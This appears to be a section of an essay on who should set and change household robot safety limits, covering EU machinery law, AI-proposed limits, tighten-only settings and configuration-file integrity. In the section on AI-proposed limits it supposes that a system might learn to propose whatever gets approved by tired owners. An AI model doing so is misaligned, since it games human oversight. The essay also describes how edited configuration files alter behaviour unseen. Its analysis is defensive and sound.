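The people who use a robot know its surroundings best. A cafe manager knows when children come in, and a laptop's owner knows where the cable runs. The owner also pays if the laptop breaks, which is a good reason to let them decide how far the laptop may move.

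Employers are in a different position because they gain from a faster robot while workers risk the injuries. At the April 2025 meeting, a representative of the European Trade Union Institute pointed out that some workers had to wear special "detectable" clothing for a protective device to work. This makes workers partly responsible for making the device work, and a visitor without the clothing may have no protection.

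In the European Union, a company that makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. A change counts only if the manufacturer didn't plan it and it increases a risk or creates a new hazard. It must also require either new protective devices that alter the safety control system or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Raising a threshold in a settings menu might meet none of these conditions. Private users who modify a machine for their own use don't take on the manufacturer's duties.

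Households also have a conflict of interest, though a milder one. Someone whose robot stops at every meal before it has cleared the table will be tempted to loosen the limits until it finishes. That person can fairly accept a risk to their own property, such as a laptop, but can't fairly accept the risk of injuring a guest's hand on the guest's behalf.

### An AI system that proposes limits

An AI system could inspect the table before each meal, notice that the cable is short and propose a limit of 4 cm for the laptop. A committee could not give one table that much attention. The system could also review thousands of past runs and suggest relaxing a limit that has caused many needless stops and prevented no damage.

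The main weakness is the approval step. A robot that proposed ten limits at each of three daily meals would need about 900 decisions a month from its owner, and few people would read them all. As with model-written rules, the owner would see only what the system had proposed, not what it had missed. If the system learned from the owner's answers, it might learn to propose whatever gets approved, and a tired owner might approve any limit that keeps the robot working.

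The system could apply stricter limits immediately and hold looser ones for a weekly review. A person would then have fewer decisions to make but would still make the riskier ones. For limits that protect people, section 1.2.1 would still prohibit any change, by the machine or its owner, that could lead to a hazardous situation.

### Listing what to protect or exempting what not to

Whoever has the authority also needs a way to specify the protected set. The check at the table lists protected objects, including the laptop and the vase. The alternative is to protect everything except what someone has exempted.

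In *SAFEMANIP*, Huang and colleagues use software that works out from the task which objects the robot will handle, where they should go and what will carry them. Most rules apply only to those objects, but the collision rule covers contacts throughout the scene, so the software can register the arm pressing against a vase that nobody listed. The benchmark's designers chose the hazards, drawing on a US workplace-safety manual and the US Food Code.

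This division can leave a gap. Suppose the arm clips the vase for half a second while moving a plate, and the vase falls over. The collision rule ignores contacts that last a second or less. The rule that objects must settle applies only to objects the robot has released, and the robot never held the vase. So the fall could go unrecorded even though the software was monitoring the whole scene.

At the table, the two approaches could use the same 5 cm limit and differ only in what it covers:

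| What the robot does | Only laptop and vase protected | Everything except plates protected |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the laptop 6 cm | Fail | Fail |
| Lifts the cup and tips it over the laptop | Pass | Fail |
| Pushes a visitor's phone off the table | Pass | Fail |
| Moves a napkin 6 cm to reach a plate | Pass | Fail |
| Breaks a plate on the edge of the sink | Pass | Pass |

The exemption approach catches the spill without any rule about liquids, because the cup had to move more than 5 cm to spill. It also protects the phone, which nobody could have listed in advance. But it fails a run for moving a napkin, which is why training can break down when any movement of an unnamed object counts against the robot. The run that breaks the plate passes because the exemption is too broad. Plates need an exemption from the rule against movement, but the robot still shouldn't break them.

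The strongest argument for protecting every object by default and listing exemptions is that people notice when an exemption is missing. If the owner forgets to exempt napkins, the robot stops and the owner adds them. With a list of protected objects instead, an owner who left out the cup would not find out until the robot spilled coffee on the laptop.

Protecting everything also means that recognition errors cause more safe runs to fail. Suppose the recogniser has an independent 1% chance per object of wrongly reporting a large movement during a run. About 2% of safe runs would fail with two protected objects, and about 18% with 20. The recogniser would only have to detect that something moved, without naming the object, but it could still miss a glass or a thin phone.

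For most homes, it seems best for the robot to protect everything by default and for the manufacturer to decide which kinds of objects a user may exempt. Users could exempt napkins and cutlery, for example, but not people or pets.

### Letting users tighten limits but not loosen them

A common-sense compromise is to let users make limits stricter but never looser. The owner could lower the laptop's limit from 5 cm to 1 cm without asking anyone, because any run that keeps to 1 cm also keeps to 5 cm. In general, a change tightens a check if

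runs that pass the new check ⊆ runs that passed the old check

where ⊆ means that every run in the first set is also in the second. A program can test this for many rules by searching for a run that the new version allows and the old one forbids.

This test works well for scoring finished runs but is less reliable as a runtime check, because stopping has risks of its own. If the owner raises the arm's minimum distance from the laptop from 20 cm to 40 cm, the change counts as a tightening under the definition, but on a small table it may force the arm to carry hot coffee close to a child. Several tightened limits can also conflict, as model-written rules can. The manufacturer would therefore have to test the strictest settings as well as the loosest.

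Taken literally, the rule also makes mistakes permanent. An owner who typed 0.1 cm instead of 1 cm couldn't correct it, because that would loosen the limit. The manufacturer could avoid this by fixing a maximum and letting users choose any value up to it. For a laptop, the maximum might be 10 cm and the factory setting 2 cm. For a limit that protects people, the factory setting could be the maximum.

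Under a strict tighten-only rule, any user could add the cup to a list of protected objects, but nobody in the household could exempt napkins, because that would loosen the limits. If a robot protects everything by default, its users therefore need to be able to loosen a few limits.

Tighten-only settings also favor the stricter person when members of a household disagree about a limit. If one person lowers it, another can't raise it again. That is reasonable when the limit protects the stricter person's laptop, but less so when it stops the robot from helping someone who can't clear the table alone.

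### Configuration files and change records

Permissions protect only the settings they cover. Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, shows how a file outside the neural network can change what a robot does. Many policies don't output movements in centimetres. They output a scaled number z for each direction, and a configuration file converts it:

movement = low + z × (high − low)

Here "low" and "high" are close to the smallest and largest movements in a set of training data. If z is 0.5 and the file gives a range from −2 to 2 cm, the arm doesn't move in that direction. If someone substitutes a file with a range from −1 to 5 cm, the same output moves the arm 2 cm.

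Tai replayed recorded demonstrations in a simulator, first with the right file and then with one from a related dataset. Successes fell from 28 out of 28 to 2 on one group of tasks, and from 26 out of 26 to none on another. A partial error also caused failures. As Tai mixed in more of the wrong values, the number of successes went from 28 to 17, 7, 0 and finally 2. An inspector who compared only the network's weights would have found no difference.

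Tai's experiment replayed fixed recordings, so the robot couldn't use its cameras to correct itself as a live policy might. It also measured whether the robot completed its tasks, not whether it broke safety rules. Still, the conversion is simple arithmetic, so the same substitution would change the commands of any robot that uses such a file. A runtime check should therefore examine the command after it has been converted to physical units.

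Safety thresholds are at least as easy to change. Editing "5" to "50" in a settings file leaves the policy, the recogniser and the rule program unchanged. So does switching the unit from centimetres to inches, which turns 5 cm into 12.7 cm. Tai recommends giving conversion files version numbers and checking them by hash, a short code that changes if the file's contents do. The same precautions would suit thresholds, protected lists and exemptions. The robot could be programmed not to start if the hash didn't match an approved version.

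A hash shows that something changed but not who changed it or why. A useful change record would also contain the old and new values, the time, the person who approved the change, the reason, and the versions of the policy and recogniser in use. After an accident, an investigator could then tell whether the manufacturer set the laptop's limit to 5 cm or somebody raised it to 5 cm that morning.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires part of this. A machine must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, and it must be able to keep a log of interventions and safety-software versions for five years after each upload. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must also record data on its software's safety decisions and keep them for one year. If an injured visitor brought a claim two years later, the list of software versions should still exist, but the data on what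 the robot detected might not. The Regulation provides for these logs only so that manufacturers can show authorities that the machine complies, and therefore gives the visitor no right to see them.

### What evidence would favour one arrangement

Records of changes to many robots' limits could show whose decisions lead to accidents. Suppose robots spent 20% of their working hours with limits that users had loosened, but 60 of 100 accidents happened in those hours. The accident rate would then be six times as high in those hours as in the rest. That would be a reason to give users less freedom to change the limits. If most accidents happened at factory settings, the manufacturers' limits would need more outside scrutiny.

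Such figures could mislead, because people who loosen limits may also give their robots harder jobs. To avoid this, a manufacturer could choose at random which households may loosen limits, within a range already known to be safe for people, and then compare broken objects and near misses in the two groups. It should also count how often people switch the robot off or clear the table themselves, since a limit that protects the laptop may still be a bad one if it makes people stop using the robot.

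Another useful study would show households, workers and committee members the same recorded runs and ask which ones they would accept. If households disagreed widely about how far a laptop may move, a single standard would suit few of them, so each household should set its own limit. There would be little reason to offer that choice for contact with a child's face if nearly everyone agreed about it.

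Certifiers and the owners who review an AI system's proposals should both be tested with planted errors. Researchers could give certifiers a robot whose limits are badly chosen but correctly enforced, and see whether they object to the limits or only check the enforcement. They could also mix unsafe proposals in with the AI system's real ones and track how many the owners reject. If owners rejected 95% of the unsafe proposals in the first week but only 40% after three months, their approval would no longer be much of a safeguard, and loosening a limit should require a second person's consent.
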